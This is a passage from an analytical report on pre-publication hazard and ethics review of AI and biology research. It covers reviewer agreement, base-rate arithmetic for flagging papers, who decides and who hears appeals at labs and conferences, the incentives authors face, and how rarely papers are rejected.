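Authors were especially vague about timing. Only 31 of the 300 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read mentioned when the effects might occur, and these typically distinguished only between immediate and later effects. That is too imprecise to help someone decide whether to hold a paper for three months. Other warnings applied to every paper in a subfield. One team wrote that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities", and that its own was no exception.

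In 2021, when impact statements were optional, about a third of accepted papers discussed their impact on society. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) studied a random sample of 231 of these discussions in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. Thirty-three mentioned malicious users, and a few scenarios kept recurring, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. Only five teams had put a safeguard in place.

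Ethics reviewers had some of the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues also read the 96 public ethics reviews, and in 14 the reviewer described the problem as part of a larger one in the subfield or field. One reviewer thought the issues raised by an image-generation paper came entirely from its general topic, not its particular advances. The reviewer may well have been right, but that gives a conference no reason to treat the paper differently from similar ones.

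These studies describe what people wrote but don't measure whether it came true. They probably also understate what authors could foresee, because authors have incentives to stay silent.

### A forecast that researchers could check

OpenAI predicted several kinds of misuse for GPT-2 and saw little sign of them in the following months. Experts in biology, by contrast, have underestimated what language models can do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent expected language models to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030. The researchers then ran a comparison and found that existing models had already done so.

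A reviewer therefore can't correct for past errors simply by worrying more or less. The virology respondents also had an easier task than most hazard reviewers, because they were forecasting a score on a defined test rather than what criminals will do with a method.

### How often reviewers agree

If two competent groups flag different papers, at least one of them is making mistakes. NeurIPS measured this kind of disagreement in 2021 as part of a larger experiment on peer review, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The organizers copied a random 10 percent of submissions and gave each copy to a separate committee. The committees did not know about the experiment. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reports came in, one set of committees flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22.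 Only three papers were on both lists.

Both committees flagged the same three papers, more than the overlap of about 0.6 expected by chance (23 × 22 ÷ 882). But 20 of the 23 papers the first committee flagged would not have been sent to ethics review if only the second committee had read them. Agreement was low partly because it is hard to reach on anything rare. The committees did no better at choosing the best papers for talks and special mention, where they picked 29 and 25 and again agreed on three.

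The specialists were more consistent once a paper reached them. Bengio and colleagues report that 202 papers received two ethics reviews that year. Their percentages imply that both reviewers saw an ethical issue in 39 percent of these papers, neither did in about 35 percent, and they disagreed on about 26 percent. The reviewers therefore agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, compared with half if they had flagged papers at random at the same rates. They disagreed more often, on about 35 percent of papers, over whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the problem.

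All of these figures cover ethical issues of every kind, including consent and copyright. Agreement about misuse alone could be better or worse.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose reviewers screen 10,000 papers, of which 10 are hazardous, and they catch 80 percent of the hazardous papers and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest. They would flag 8 hazardous papers and about 500 harmless ones. Fewer than one flagged paper in 60 would be hazardous, even though the reviewers would be right about nearly 95 percent of all papers. False flags would outnumber true ones because harmless papers are so much more common.

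A review like this would be a very poor way to decide which papers to reject, but it could work well as a first stage that reduces 10,000 papers to a number specialists can examine. Suppose the specialists recognize 90 percent of the hazardous papers that reach them and mistake 5 percent of the harmless ones for hazardous. The table shows the result and how it changes if the first stage flags more papers.

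| First stage | Papers it flags | Hazardous papers among them | Papers left after the specialists | Hazardous papers among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80 percent, wrongly flags 5 percent | About 508 | 8 | About 32 | About 7 |
| Catches 95 percent, wrongly flags 10 percent | About 1,009 | 9 or 10 | About 59 | 8 or 9 |

After the second stage, more than one in five of the remaining papers is hazardous in the first case, enough to justify a serious conversation with the authors. The specialists can't catch a hazardous paper that the first stage missed, so the first stage should flag too many papers rather than too few. At three hours per paper, the version that flags more freely takes about 1,500 more hours of specialists' time and catches one or two more hazardous papers. That time is worth spending if the hazard is a pandemic, but probably not if it is a slightly better way to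 bypass spam filters.

The calculation also implies that a flag should place very little burden on authors, since nearly all of those flagged have done nothing dangerous. It means, too, that the second stage has to bring new knowledge, for example from a bank fraud investigator. If the specialists have the same training and ask the same questions as the first reviewers, they will tend to repeat the first reviewers' mistakes, and the second stage will remove far fewer false flags than the table suggests.

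Conferences already work roughly this way. At NAACL in 2021, reviewers sent 143 of the 1,797 main-track submissions, or 8 percent, to the ethics committee. The committee's chairs first removed the papers that reviewers seemed to have flagged by mistake. NeurIPS (2022) reports that 81 papers in its datasets and benchmarks track went to ethics review and 31 had confirmed issues. That share is far higher than one in 60 because problems with consent or privacy are much more common than research that could enable serious harm.

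The first stage may catch less than the assumed 80 percent. The second set of NeurIPS committees flagged 22 papers, and the first set flagged only three of them. If all 22 flags were correct, the first set caught 14 percent of those papers. Many of the flags were probably mistaken, so the real figure should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

### Screening papers with AI

Software could take over the first stage, since it can apply the same questions to every paper. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used AI-assisted screening to look for dual-use research of concern in about 52,000 preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025, more than any volunteer committee could read.

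The base-rate problem also applies to automated screening. A screener that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 52,000 harmless preprints would produce 520 false alarms. Machine learning also lacks written categories of concern like biology's, so a screener for its papers would need looser instructions. It might repeat the same errors, whereas human reviewers' errors vary.

No published test seems to measure how well AI systems identify hazardous machine-learning papers. A fair test would mix papers that experts had independently judged hazardous with a much larger number of harmless ones, and count both the misses and the false flags. It would also need papers newer than the system's training data. A current language model would easily flag the transformer paper, for example, because its training data covers what came afterwards.

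### Two replies to the sceptics

One reply is that reviewers don't have to foresee everything at the start if they review the work again later, as RAND's framework requires. Kaffee and colleagues note that harms are often easier to identify once researchers have produced something. The history of the transformer supports this, since a reviewer in 2017 would have been assessing a translation system, but by 2019 OpenAI's staff had a model that wrote fake news articles.

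But by then the transformer was public, and a later review could only restrict what people built with it. OpenAI built GPT-2, so Google would have had no say over that model even if it had reviewed its own project every month. Repeated review is most useful when one organization controls the whole path from the idea to the hazardous result, as the voice-cloning team's laboratory does.

The other reply is that if the possible harm is severe and irreversible, a rough idea of the risk may be enough to justify caution. In the biorisk study, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained several capabilities, including the virology skill. The difference is 1,200 expected deaths a year. Even if the experts overestimated the increase tenfold, 120 deaths a year would justify considerable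 inconvenience. The experts also thought that safeguards on the models, together with compulsory screening of DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to 0.4 percent, so a cautious policy need not mean withholding research.

This reasoning works when reviewers can recognize dangerous work by its subject, as they can with research on making viruses more transmissible. It is much less helpful for general methods, because almost any of them might eventually contribute to something terrible. Conjecture responds to this problem by keeping its research secret by default. It then doesn't have to predict which projects are dangerous, but it also holds back harmless ones.

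## Who decides, who can appeal, and how researchers respond

Reviewers will often disagree when they can't reliably predict misuse, so someone needs the authority to decide. That person may benefit from publication or from secrecy, and the author may not be able to appeal the decision. Authors also have some power, because many reviews begin only if an author reports a possible hazard.

### The cases side by side

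Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) discloses much more about who may decide what than most organizations have published. In the table, "not public" means the organization has not published an answer, though it may have an internal rule.

| Case | What triggers review | Who decides | The decider's interest | Reasons for the author | Appeal | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
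| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | The US government sent the manuscripts to its board | Journals and authors, on official advice | Journals gain from publishing, the government gained little either way | Yes, in writing | No formal route known, but the board reviewed revised papers | The board's findings and votes |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Not public | Not public | Publicity from release, a lead from secrecy | Explained to everyone in public posts | Not public | The company's own explanations |
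| MIRI, 2018 policy | Results stay internal by default | Not public | Little commercial interest | Not public | Not public | The reasons for the policy, not the decisions |
| Conjecture | Anyone can ask for secrecy | To publish, every project member and most of the outside advisers | A lead from secrecy | A member who blocks publication need not give any | None in the policy | Advisers see the work in question |
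| Anthropic, research papers | Difficult cases go to a formal review | Not public | A lead from secrecy, recruits from publication | Not public | Not public | Nothing about individual decisions |
| Google, 2020 | A list of sensitive topics | Executives, in the Gebru dispute | Protecting products and reputation | Gebru heard them read aloud | None to an independent person | What employees leaked |
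| Microsoft's Paraphrase Project | The authors' own concern | The authors, then *Science* | Credit from publishing | Yes, from the journal | Resubmission | The paper, and the data if IBBIS approves |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not public | Not public | Good relations with companies and ministers | Not public | Not public | The findings it publishes |
| NIST | Every manuscript for an outside publisher | An Editorial Review Board | The agency's reputation | Yes, with the changes needed | Up to NIST's director | The procedure, not the reviews |
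| Stanford's ethics review | An application for certain grants | The funder, on a faculty panel's advice | A stake in the university's research | Yes, in writing | A reply to the panel | Totals and some examples |
| NeurIPS | A reviewer or area chair flags the paper | Area chairs, or program chairs in extreme cases | Little, though some referees work for rivals | Yes | A reply before the decision | Ethics reviews that authors choose to release |

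NIST is the only organization in the table that publishes a process for appealing to someone above the original decision maker, but its published criteria don't cover misuse. The procedures that do consider misuse offer at most a chance to reply. A reply can correct a panel's misreading of the paper, but it helps much less when the panel is defending its own judgement of a paper it understood.

The companies have reasons both to publish research and to withhold it. Wasil and colleagues point out that publishing can attract investors and talented researchers. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay based partly on conversations with laboratory staff, suggests why executives might keep even safety research to themselves. They may want to sell the safest model or be ready before their competitors when regulation tightens. They may also have found a safety technique that works but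 costs too much, and fear criticism for not using it.

The essay describes these motives as speculative. Its best evidence comes from another industry. A 2025 study of why self-driving-car companies rarely share crash data found that employees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called data "the new gold".

Someone with a stake in a decision can still decide correctly, but outsiders have more reason to want an explanation when the decision benefits the company making it, as when a laboratory withholds a faster training method. They can more easily trust a decision that goes against the company's interests. The essay proposes that outside auditors, bound by non-disclosure agreements, read all of a laboratory's safety research and certify that it publishes enough. No outsider currently appears to have that kind of access at any of the companies in the table.

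### Four kinds of decider

A single coordinator can answer a question the same day, and only one more person has to learn each secret, but the review is limited to what that person knows. At Conjecture the coordinator was also the chief executive. The policy lists this as an advantage because whoever runs the company should know what it is working on. He therefore knew every secret, but he also had the largest stake in the company's success.

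A line manager is about as fast and usually knows the work already. But managers rarely know much about bank fraud or virology, and they influence the authors' pay and promotion. Los Alamos makes up for managers' limited expertise by also having someone trained in classification review the work. Adding more managers, as DeepMind reportedly did for some papers, takes longer and makes the review little more independent, because they all work for the same company.

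An internal committee can combine several kinds of expertise. According to Wasil and colleagues, DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee in 2022 that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. If a committee decides only at such meetings, a paper waits a week on average before anyone discusses it, which is still short compared with the five and a half weeks that the American biosecurity board spent on the bird-flu papers. However, the members all depend on the same employer. Wasil and colleagues want company leaders to support the board openly and take its decisions seriously, but recording votes without names would probably better protect a member who fears retaliation.

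An outside panel is the most independent of the four, but it is slow to assemble, and the laboratory must show the paper to people it does not employ. Those people may also share the laboratory's outlook. When Conjecture published its policy, it was considering four well-known AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as the outsiders whose approval it would seek before publishing. All four had commented on the policy. They could well have spotted a hazard that Conjecture's staff missed, but they were less likely to question whether the company worried about the right hazards.

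A laboratory can combine these arrangements. A coordinator could clear the plainly harmless papers, a committee could decide the rest, and an outsider could hear appeals. If a leading laboratory needs only three to ten full reviews a year, as Wasil and colleagues expected, the outsider would see very few papers, so slowness and leaks would matter much less.

### Appeals when the reasons are sensitive

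Authors usually know the hazardous material already because they wrote it. Reviewers can therefore tell them which passage is the problem, who might misuse it and what change would be enough, even when they need to keep this explanation from the public.

Cases are difficult when the reviewers' reason comes from outside the paper. Suppose another team at the voice-cloning company has learned in confidence that 40 banks use the same identity check as the three in the appendix. The appendix is then far more dangerous than its authors realize, but the reviewers can't explain why without revealing the other team's secret.

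Under Conjecture's policy, the coordinator can keep a colleague off a secret project because of private information that nobody else is responsible for checking. The company could let another executive check it, perhaps with outside reviewers, as the policy already allows when the coordinator is suspected of a leak.

For the voice-cloning paper, a fair appeal would need several things:

- A new decision maker, who took no part in the refusal and may read both the paper and the secret reason.
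- A summary for the authors. It might tell them that information from outside their project makes the settings riskier than they look, and that removing the settings would be enough.
- Someone who can see the secret reason and argue the authors' side. This person might discover, for example, that most of the 40 banks have already replaced the check.
- A deadline for the decision, and a date on which the refusal lapses unless someone renews it.
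- A written decision, which the company stores with its restricted files. It could still publish the number of appeals and how many succeeded.

The authors also need to know that they won't lose their jobs for appealing. Conjecture promises not to dismiss anyone for raising a concern in good faith, unless the person has leaked something especially serious.

Wasil and colleagues propose an appeal for authors whose findings would otherwise go into a private repository. A team could get an exemption by showing that the benefits of publishing, for instance to safety research, outweigh the risks. The proposal's catastrophic risk review board could decide. If that board had recommended secrecy in the first place, the appeal would only be a second hearing before the same people.

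An appeal can also end in a compromise, such as sharing the finding with other developers instead of publishing it. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement drafted by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capabilities. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, it is unclear how binding the agreement is. Sharing a finding this way would warn the companies that need to know, but the researchers could not list it as a publication.

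### What researchers say about review

Surveys suggest that most researchers accept the principle of review. In a survey published in 2021, a clear majority of 524 researchers who had presented work at leading machine-learning conferences said that institutions should assess the possible harms of research before publishing it. This result is now mainly of historical interest, since the survey predates ChatGPT and most of the procedures in the table. Researchers who approve of review in general may also be less willing to wait six months for a decision on their own paper.

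Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, found even stronger support in a much narrower group. They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey in April and May 2023, and 51 responded. The survey covered 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and 98% of respondents agreed that such companies should review research internally before publication.

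The respondents were chosen for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so they were likely to favor precautions. On average they agreed with all 50 practices, which makes the 98 percent less striking. Even this group was less supportive of letting competing laboratories scrutinize one another than of review by a researcher's own employer. About 15 percent opposed scrutiny between laboratories, which was among the highest levels of opposition to any practice on the list.

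*Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports on a newer and larger survey, in which a University College London team asked AI researchers in summer 2024 about their values, their hopes for the technology and their views on the public's role. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team questioned more than 4,000 researchers, and that the results suggested they were not concerned about an existential threat from AI. That finding doesn't show whether they want hazard review, which also covers smaller harms such as bank fraud. No later survey seems to have put the 2021 question to a broad sample of machine-learning researchers.

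### An author decides whether to flag a paper

Researchers gain jobs, credit and priority by publishing, and review delays them and risks letting somebody else publish first. Suppose the voice-cloning paper's lead author must decide whether to tick the box that sends the paper to hazard review. The numbers in this example are invented.

A researcher gains 100 career points if she publishes first and 40 if she publishes after a rival. Each month there is a 10 percent chance that a rival publishes the same method. If she doesn't flag her paper for hazard review, it comes out immediately, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone later notices the hazard and she loses all 100 points in the scandal. If she flags it, reviewers take six months and then approve it with small changes. Her chance of still being first is then 0.9^6, or about 53 percent.

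| Her choice | Calculation | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Don't flag | 100 − 0.10 × 100 | 90 |
| Flag, with a six-month review | 0.53 × 100 + 0.47 × 40 | 72 |
| Flag, with a one-month deadline | 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 40 | 94 |
| Flag, with a six-month review and a recorded priority date | 0.53 × 100 + 0.47 × 80 | 91 |
| Flag, with both the deadline and the recorded date | 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 80 | 98 |

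Without a deadline or a recorded date, flagging leaves her 18 points worse off. She may do it anyway because she doesn't want to help fraudsters, but the procedure then depends on her conscience. A one-month deadline, or any deadline of up to about seven weeks, would leave her better off flagging.

The recorded date lets her prove she had the result before her rival. Under the table's assumptions, this raises the value of publishing second from 40 points to 80. If it raised the value only to 70, the six-month review would be worth 86 points to her, and she would again do better by keeping quiet. The deadline is therefore the more dependable remedy in this example.

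If papers are automatically approved when the panel misses its deadline, an overworked panel will let dangerous ones through. Automatic refusal would mean the deadline gives the author no protection. A laboratory could instead send overdue cases to a more senior person, who would have to decide within a few days.

The laboratory could also make concealment riskier. If the chance of being found out rose from 10 to 30 percent, not flagging would be worth 70 points, slightly less than the six-month review. But an author who flags a paper only for fear of being caught still has an incentive to make it sound as harmless as possible.

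### Recording a priority date

Scientists have long wanted to claim a discovery without revealing it. In the seventeenth century, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the anagram "ceiiinosssttuv". Rearranged, the letters spell *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force". (Wasil and colleagues, who use the example, give a different Latin sentence, but its letters don't match the anagram.)

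A cryptographic hash serves the same purpose today. The private time-stamped repository that Wasil and colleagues propose would hold the entire paper, so a later reader could check how complete the work was. They note that social scientists already use a similar system, in which a team can register a time-stamped plan for a trial and keep the files closed until it has finished the analysis and decides to publish.

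The proposal has some weaknesses, several of which its authors acknowledge. If two papers on the same finding come out one after the other, they will probably share the citations and press coverage, even if time stamps show who made the finding first. The repository would need strong protection against theft, since it would hold the findings that laboratories considered most dangerous to release. The proposal could also reduce how much useful safety research is published.

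A recorded date helps least at the start of a career. A doctoral student who applies for jobs this winter can't show a hiring committee a paper that is still withheld. The repository could perhaps confirm that the paper exists and that independent experts thought well of it, but employers would have to be willing to count that.

### Documented responses

Researchers who expect trouble from a review can respond in several ways. Most documented examples come from companies protecting their reputation or commercial lead, so they are weaker evidence of how researchers respond to a panel worried about misuse.

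Softened wording is the best documented response, because Nicholas Carlini's email lists words that Google's lawyers made him and his co-authors change. Authors may also soften a paper beforehand to avoid an argument, but readers can rarely tell from a draft why someone chose a mild word.

Current and former OpenAI employees have described such pressure differently. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports a former policy researcher's account that approval had come to involve more hurdles, and that policy papers were much harder to publish if they raised a problem without offering a solution. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that most of its research relevant to such risks was published, but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. All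 three may be right, since researchers can react differently to the same discouraging remark.

Researchers also change topic. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, more than a fifth of respondents said they tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Soares reported that worry about consequences had led MIRI researchers to avoid promising lines of thought. Neither group was trying to escape a review panel. The problem at MIRI was that researchers had to worry alone, and a colleague to consult might have helped. Conjecture gives its staff the example of an employee who thinks of experiments for a public project but suspects they could advance capabilities. It suggests that the employee talk privately with the project leader or the coordinator instead of silently dropping the idea or discussing it with everyone.

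Some research goes unpublished even though nobody forbids it. One Anthropic researcher described colleagues as "generally very free to publish" but said that teams weigh the usefulness of a paper against the effort. A long approval process adds to that effort and could lead a team not to publish a harmless paper. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. However, *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished safety work.

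Finally, some researchers quit, including Tom Cunningham at OpenAI and several scientists at DeepMind. Their known complaints were about restrictions imposed for commercial or reputational reasons. Leaving doesn't let a researcher publish the paper, because the employer usually keeps the data and code, and the researcher may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. But researchers take their knowledge with them. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", so a competitor may learn of a withheld idea well before the public does.

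### Responses that remain conjecture

Authors could submit a paper for review so late that nobody has time to object. Google accused Gebru's team of leaving too little time for review, but that dispute doesn't show that anyone was late on purpose. Researchers finish papers at the last minute even when they aren't trying to avoid objections.

Researchers could also write vaguely to hide a hazard from reviewers. The first version of Microsoft's Paraphrase paper left out details to protect the public, which made it too vague for *Science*. Reviewers would have trouble telling such caution from evasion, because the missing details are the ones they need to judge the risk.

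Once an author posts a preprint, a conference loses most of its power to limit the hazard, even if the author only wanted to establish priority. The nearest documented case of defiance is the Gebru paper, which its outside authors could publish without Google's permission. An employee who posted a paper on their own could lose their job.

Not flagging a hazard is probably the easiest response and the hardest to detect. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a way to train AI agents to do machine-learning research, answered "not applicable" to the conference-style question about safeguards, explaining that it was not currently releasing high-risk generative models or scraped datasets. That is a reasonable answer to a question about data and models. But an organization worried about speeding up AI might well want to review a paper on automating AI research, and the form gave the authors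 no reason to mention that concern.

There is no sign that they were avoiding scrutiny. No published study seems to have measured how often authors do, and any who succeeded would go uncounted. A conference could get a rough estimate by asking specialists to read a random sample of unflagged papers in full, including the appendices. If a paper turned out to be hazardous, the conference could ask its authors whether they had noticed the danger.

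## How often review blocks, delays or changes a paper

Conferences and journals that have published totals rarely reject a paper because of the harm it might do. NeurIPS rejected about one submission in 2,400 on ethical grounds in 2020 and one in 9,122 in 2021. In an earlier period, the Nature group of journals rejected none of 74,000 biology submissions over their potential for misuse. There are far fewer figures on how often review changes or delays a paper.

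### Counts from AI conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS sent 13 papers to ethics reviewers and rejected four, according to the organizers' account quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021). VentureBeat (2020) also reported four rejections. The conference received 9,467 full papers that year (Synced, *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List*, 2020), so the four rejections amounted to 0.04 percent of submissions.

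That figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. Ethics reviewers saw a flagged paper only if its technical reviews were strong, so the figure excludes hazardous papers rejected for weak experiments. Reviewers could also flag a paper for unfair bias or improper use of data, so the number rejected for enabling misuse could be from zero to four.

The following year, Bengio and colleagues recorded one rejection on ethical grounds among 9,122 main-track submissions. The chairs thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. Eight more papers were accepted on condition that their authors made changes, and all eight later received final acceptance. The fall from four rejections to one may be due to chance. If the underlying rate was the same in both years, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time.

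In its retrospective on 2022, NeurIPS reports that the ethics chairs found concerns about four papers in the datasets track serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. They left the decision to the track's chairs, and the retrospective does not give the outcome. The 2023 retrospective gives only the number of flagged papers, 502 of 13,321.

The share of flagged papers fell from 4.4 to 3.8 percent. The 2023 organizers thought this showed that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but main-track reviewers also had to name a specific concern for the first time that year, which probably discouraged careless flags.

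The category closest to misuse was "inappropriate potential applications and impact". Reviewers chose it for 76 of the 12,345 main-track papers in 2023, or 0.6 percent.

According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers and the ethics chairs selected 75 for full review. About 20 of those dropped out before that review. Of the rest, one had no ethical problem, 24 had minor problems, 27 had major ones, and the committee recommended rejecting four. Attacks on language models were among the most common topics, so at least some of the concerns probably involved misuse. The chairs did not report the total number of submissions.

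### Biology's longer record

Biologists have counted such cases for longer and found even fewer. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, gathered figures from journals and funders, and cited a 2009 article by van Aken and Hunger on journals' biosecurity policies as showing the same pattern. After the American Society for Microbiology's journals adopted guidelines on harmful papers in 2003, they sent three of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra biosecurity review. The Nature group identified 28 submissions with dual-use potential between 2005 and 2008. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned down both on scientific merit.

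Many journals did little to look for dual-use research. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey that David Resnik and colleagues sent to 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7 percent had a written dual-use policy, and 5.8 percent had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. *One Study, Two Paths* also mentions an editor who had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use".

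The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) counted projects instead of papers. In early 2012 it examined 785 projects that used especially dangerous pathogens or toxins and designated ten as DURC. All ten were among the 381 projects at outside institutions, and none were among the 404 in NIH's own laboratories. If projects in both groups were equally likely to be designated, the chance of all ten being at outside institutions would be less than one in 1,000. NIH's own scientists may have done different work, or its assessors may have applied the definition more narrowly.

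German universities and institutes have committees that advise on research with security risks. Leopoldina's *Security-relevant research in times of geopolitical polarisation* (2025) reports that these committees discussed 124 cases across all fields from 2016 to 2023 and gave nine of them (7 percent) wholly negative votes. The 124 cases include only research that somebody thought worth bringing to a committee.

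| Where and when | Papers or projects considered | Flagged | Known result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | 13 went to ethics review | 4 rejected | Computational Complexity, Synced |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted after changes | Bengio and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4 recommendations to reject or accept on conditions | NeurIPS, NeurIPS |
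| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | Not given | NeurIPS |
| ACL 2024 | Not given | 391 | 4 recommendations to reject | ACL |
| Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | Not given | Rappert |
| Nature group, 2005–08 | 74,000 | 28 | None rejected | Rappert |
| NIH projects, early 2012 | 785 | 10 | Not given | Rappert |
| German committees, 2016–23 | Not given | 124 | 9 wholly negative votes | Leopoldina |

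The flagged shares run from 0.02 percent at the microbiology journals to more than 4 percent at NeurIPS in 2022. NeurIPS reviewers also flag papers for copyright and consent problems, while the journals counted only biosecurity concerns, so the gap doesn't measure how dangerous each field is. NIH's 1.3 percent is high because it started from projects that already involved dangerous organisms.

### What individual cases can replace

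The evidence about company laboratories in earlier sections consists of individual cases, which can show that a practice exists and how it works. The leaked Google drafts show that reviewers asked for softer wording in at least three papers, and the history of GPT-2 shows that a company can hold back a model for nine months. We can't calculate how often review has such effects from these cases, because they don't include the number of papers that went through unchanged.

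Nobody can estimate the number of refusals from leaks without knowing what share of refusals leak. Three publicly known refusals at a company would probably mean about six in total if half of all refusals become public, but about 300 if one in 100 does. Known cases also exaggerate the typical delay, because a two-week delay isn't very newsworthy.

### What a count of zero shows

The Nature group's record of no rejections does not prove that its rejection rate was exactly zero. Suppose each submission has the same small chance, p, of being rejected over potential misuse, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no rejections among n papers is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

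(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small values of p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n. With 74,000 submissions, the bound is 3/74,000, or about one in 25,000. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one rejection. At a rate of one in 10,000, for example, the journals would have expected about seven rejections, and the chance of having none would have been less than one in 1,000.

The bound is much weaker for the papers that editors had identified as dual-use. There were only 28 of these and none were rejected, which gives an upper bound of about 10 percent. An editor who would reject one flagged paper in 30 would still have about a 39 percent chance of rejecting none of the 28. Similarly, Stanford's panel supported all 41 proposals in its first year, which is consistent with an underlying refusal rate of up to about 7 percent.

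A company laboratory would have even less data. If it conducted ten full reviews a year and never refused a paper, it would need 30 years of records to show that its refusal rate was below 1 percent. Several laboratories could show this sooner by pooling their figures, provided they counted the same things.

The formula also can't be used to estimate how many papers were hazardous, because it only puts a bound on how often these editors, using their own standards, would have rejected a submission. The bound would be the same if they had approved every dangerous manuscript they received.

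### Why refusals might be rare

Hazardous papers may be uncommon. Most machine-learning papers report modest improvements to existing methods, and a reviewer who approves nearly all of them may be right. Independent experts could test this by reading a random sample of approved papers, but if one paper in 1,000 is hazardous, the sample would need about 3,000 papers for a 95 percent chance of including even one. At three hours per paper, reading them would take 9,000 hours. The experts could save time by sampling more heavily from subjects such as voice cloning and software vulnerabilities, then adjusting the estimate to account for the uneven sampling.

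Weak review would also produce this low figure. Separate NeurIPS committees flagged mostly different papers in 2021, so many problems probably went unnoticed. Germany has at least 122 committees for security-relevant research, according to the DFG, its national research foundation, and they have averaged about one case each in eight years. The contacts who answered the DFG's latest survey rated their committee's visibility within their institution at less than 50 percent on average. Only 72 of the 142 contacts answered, so the committees may have handled more cases than the surveys recorded.

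Reviewers may also approve nearly every paper, even when they notice a hazard, because they apply a standard that almost no paper could fail. Rappert argues that they tend to assume research will bring benefits but want evidence for the risks. They also judge each paper separately, and since most papers add only a little to earlier work, reviewers can easily say that the danger already existed.

Planting test papers would help measure the quality of review. With the program chairs' agreement, specialists could write 20 convincing submissions that each contained a hazard, and see how many the reviewers flagged. If reviewers caught only eight, a low rejection rate would be weak evidence that few submissions were hazardous. The organizers would have to compensate reviewers for their time and tell them in advance that such tests might happen, to avoid the mistake of the University of Minnesota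 researchers who sent flawed patches to Linux maintainers without warning them.

Authors may have held back the dangerous part of their work before anyone else saw it. In a 2007 survey of American scientists that Rappert describes, nearly one in six said they had changed their research, or how they communicated it, because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16 percent of those invited completed the survey, and people who had made a change may have been more likely to answer. In a 2013 case, researchers who had found a new type of botulinum toxin consulted federal agencies and then withheld its genetic sequence until an antitoxin was available. The journal agreed, so the paper would appear in a count of rejections and acceptances as an ordinary acceptance.

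Machine-learning researchers also seem willing to withhold some of their work. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) found that 84 percent of respondents thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 percent thought they must always share the trained model. The respondents may have had commercial or practical reasons in mind as well as safety.

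Some authors withdraw their papers after a reviewer raises a concern. Bengio and colleagues found that authors withdrew 29 percent of flagged papers, compared with 20 percent of all submissions. That is about 24 more withdrawals than the overall rate would give, compared with the single rejection that year. At ACL in 2024, authors saw their reviews before deciding whether to put a paper forward for the conference. They put forward 19 of the 24 papers with minor ethical problems, but only eight of the roughly 30 with major problems or a recommendation to reject.

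These differences don't prove that ethical concerns led authors to withdraw. Reviewers sometimes flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, and a paper with careless ethics may also have had careless experiments. Organizers could learn more by surveying authors anonymously about why they withdrew and checking whether the paper later appeared elsewhere with the hazard still in it.

Reviewers can often get a paper changed without rejecting it, as with the eight conditional acceptances at NeurIPS in 2021. In biology, *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* reports that editors have almost always published disputed papers on enhanced viruses in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety and security. The added detail leaves the hazardous method in the paper. Someone would have to compare the submitted and published versions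 to tell whether a change reduced the danger.

*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists papers from the famous disputes over research on the 1918 flu, two strains of bird flu and horsepox. Editors or outside advisers eventually cleared all of them for publication. A table of final decisions alone would show no refusals and would omit the months of delay in the H5N1 bird flu case.

### A minimum record

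Rappert complained that information about biosecurity reviews was too fragmentary to learn from, and AI conferences have a similar problem. ACL's ethics chairs asked future organizers to share statistics from several years and to tell the ethics chairs which papers the conference accepted.

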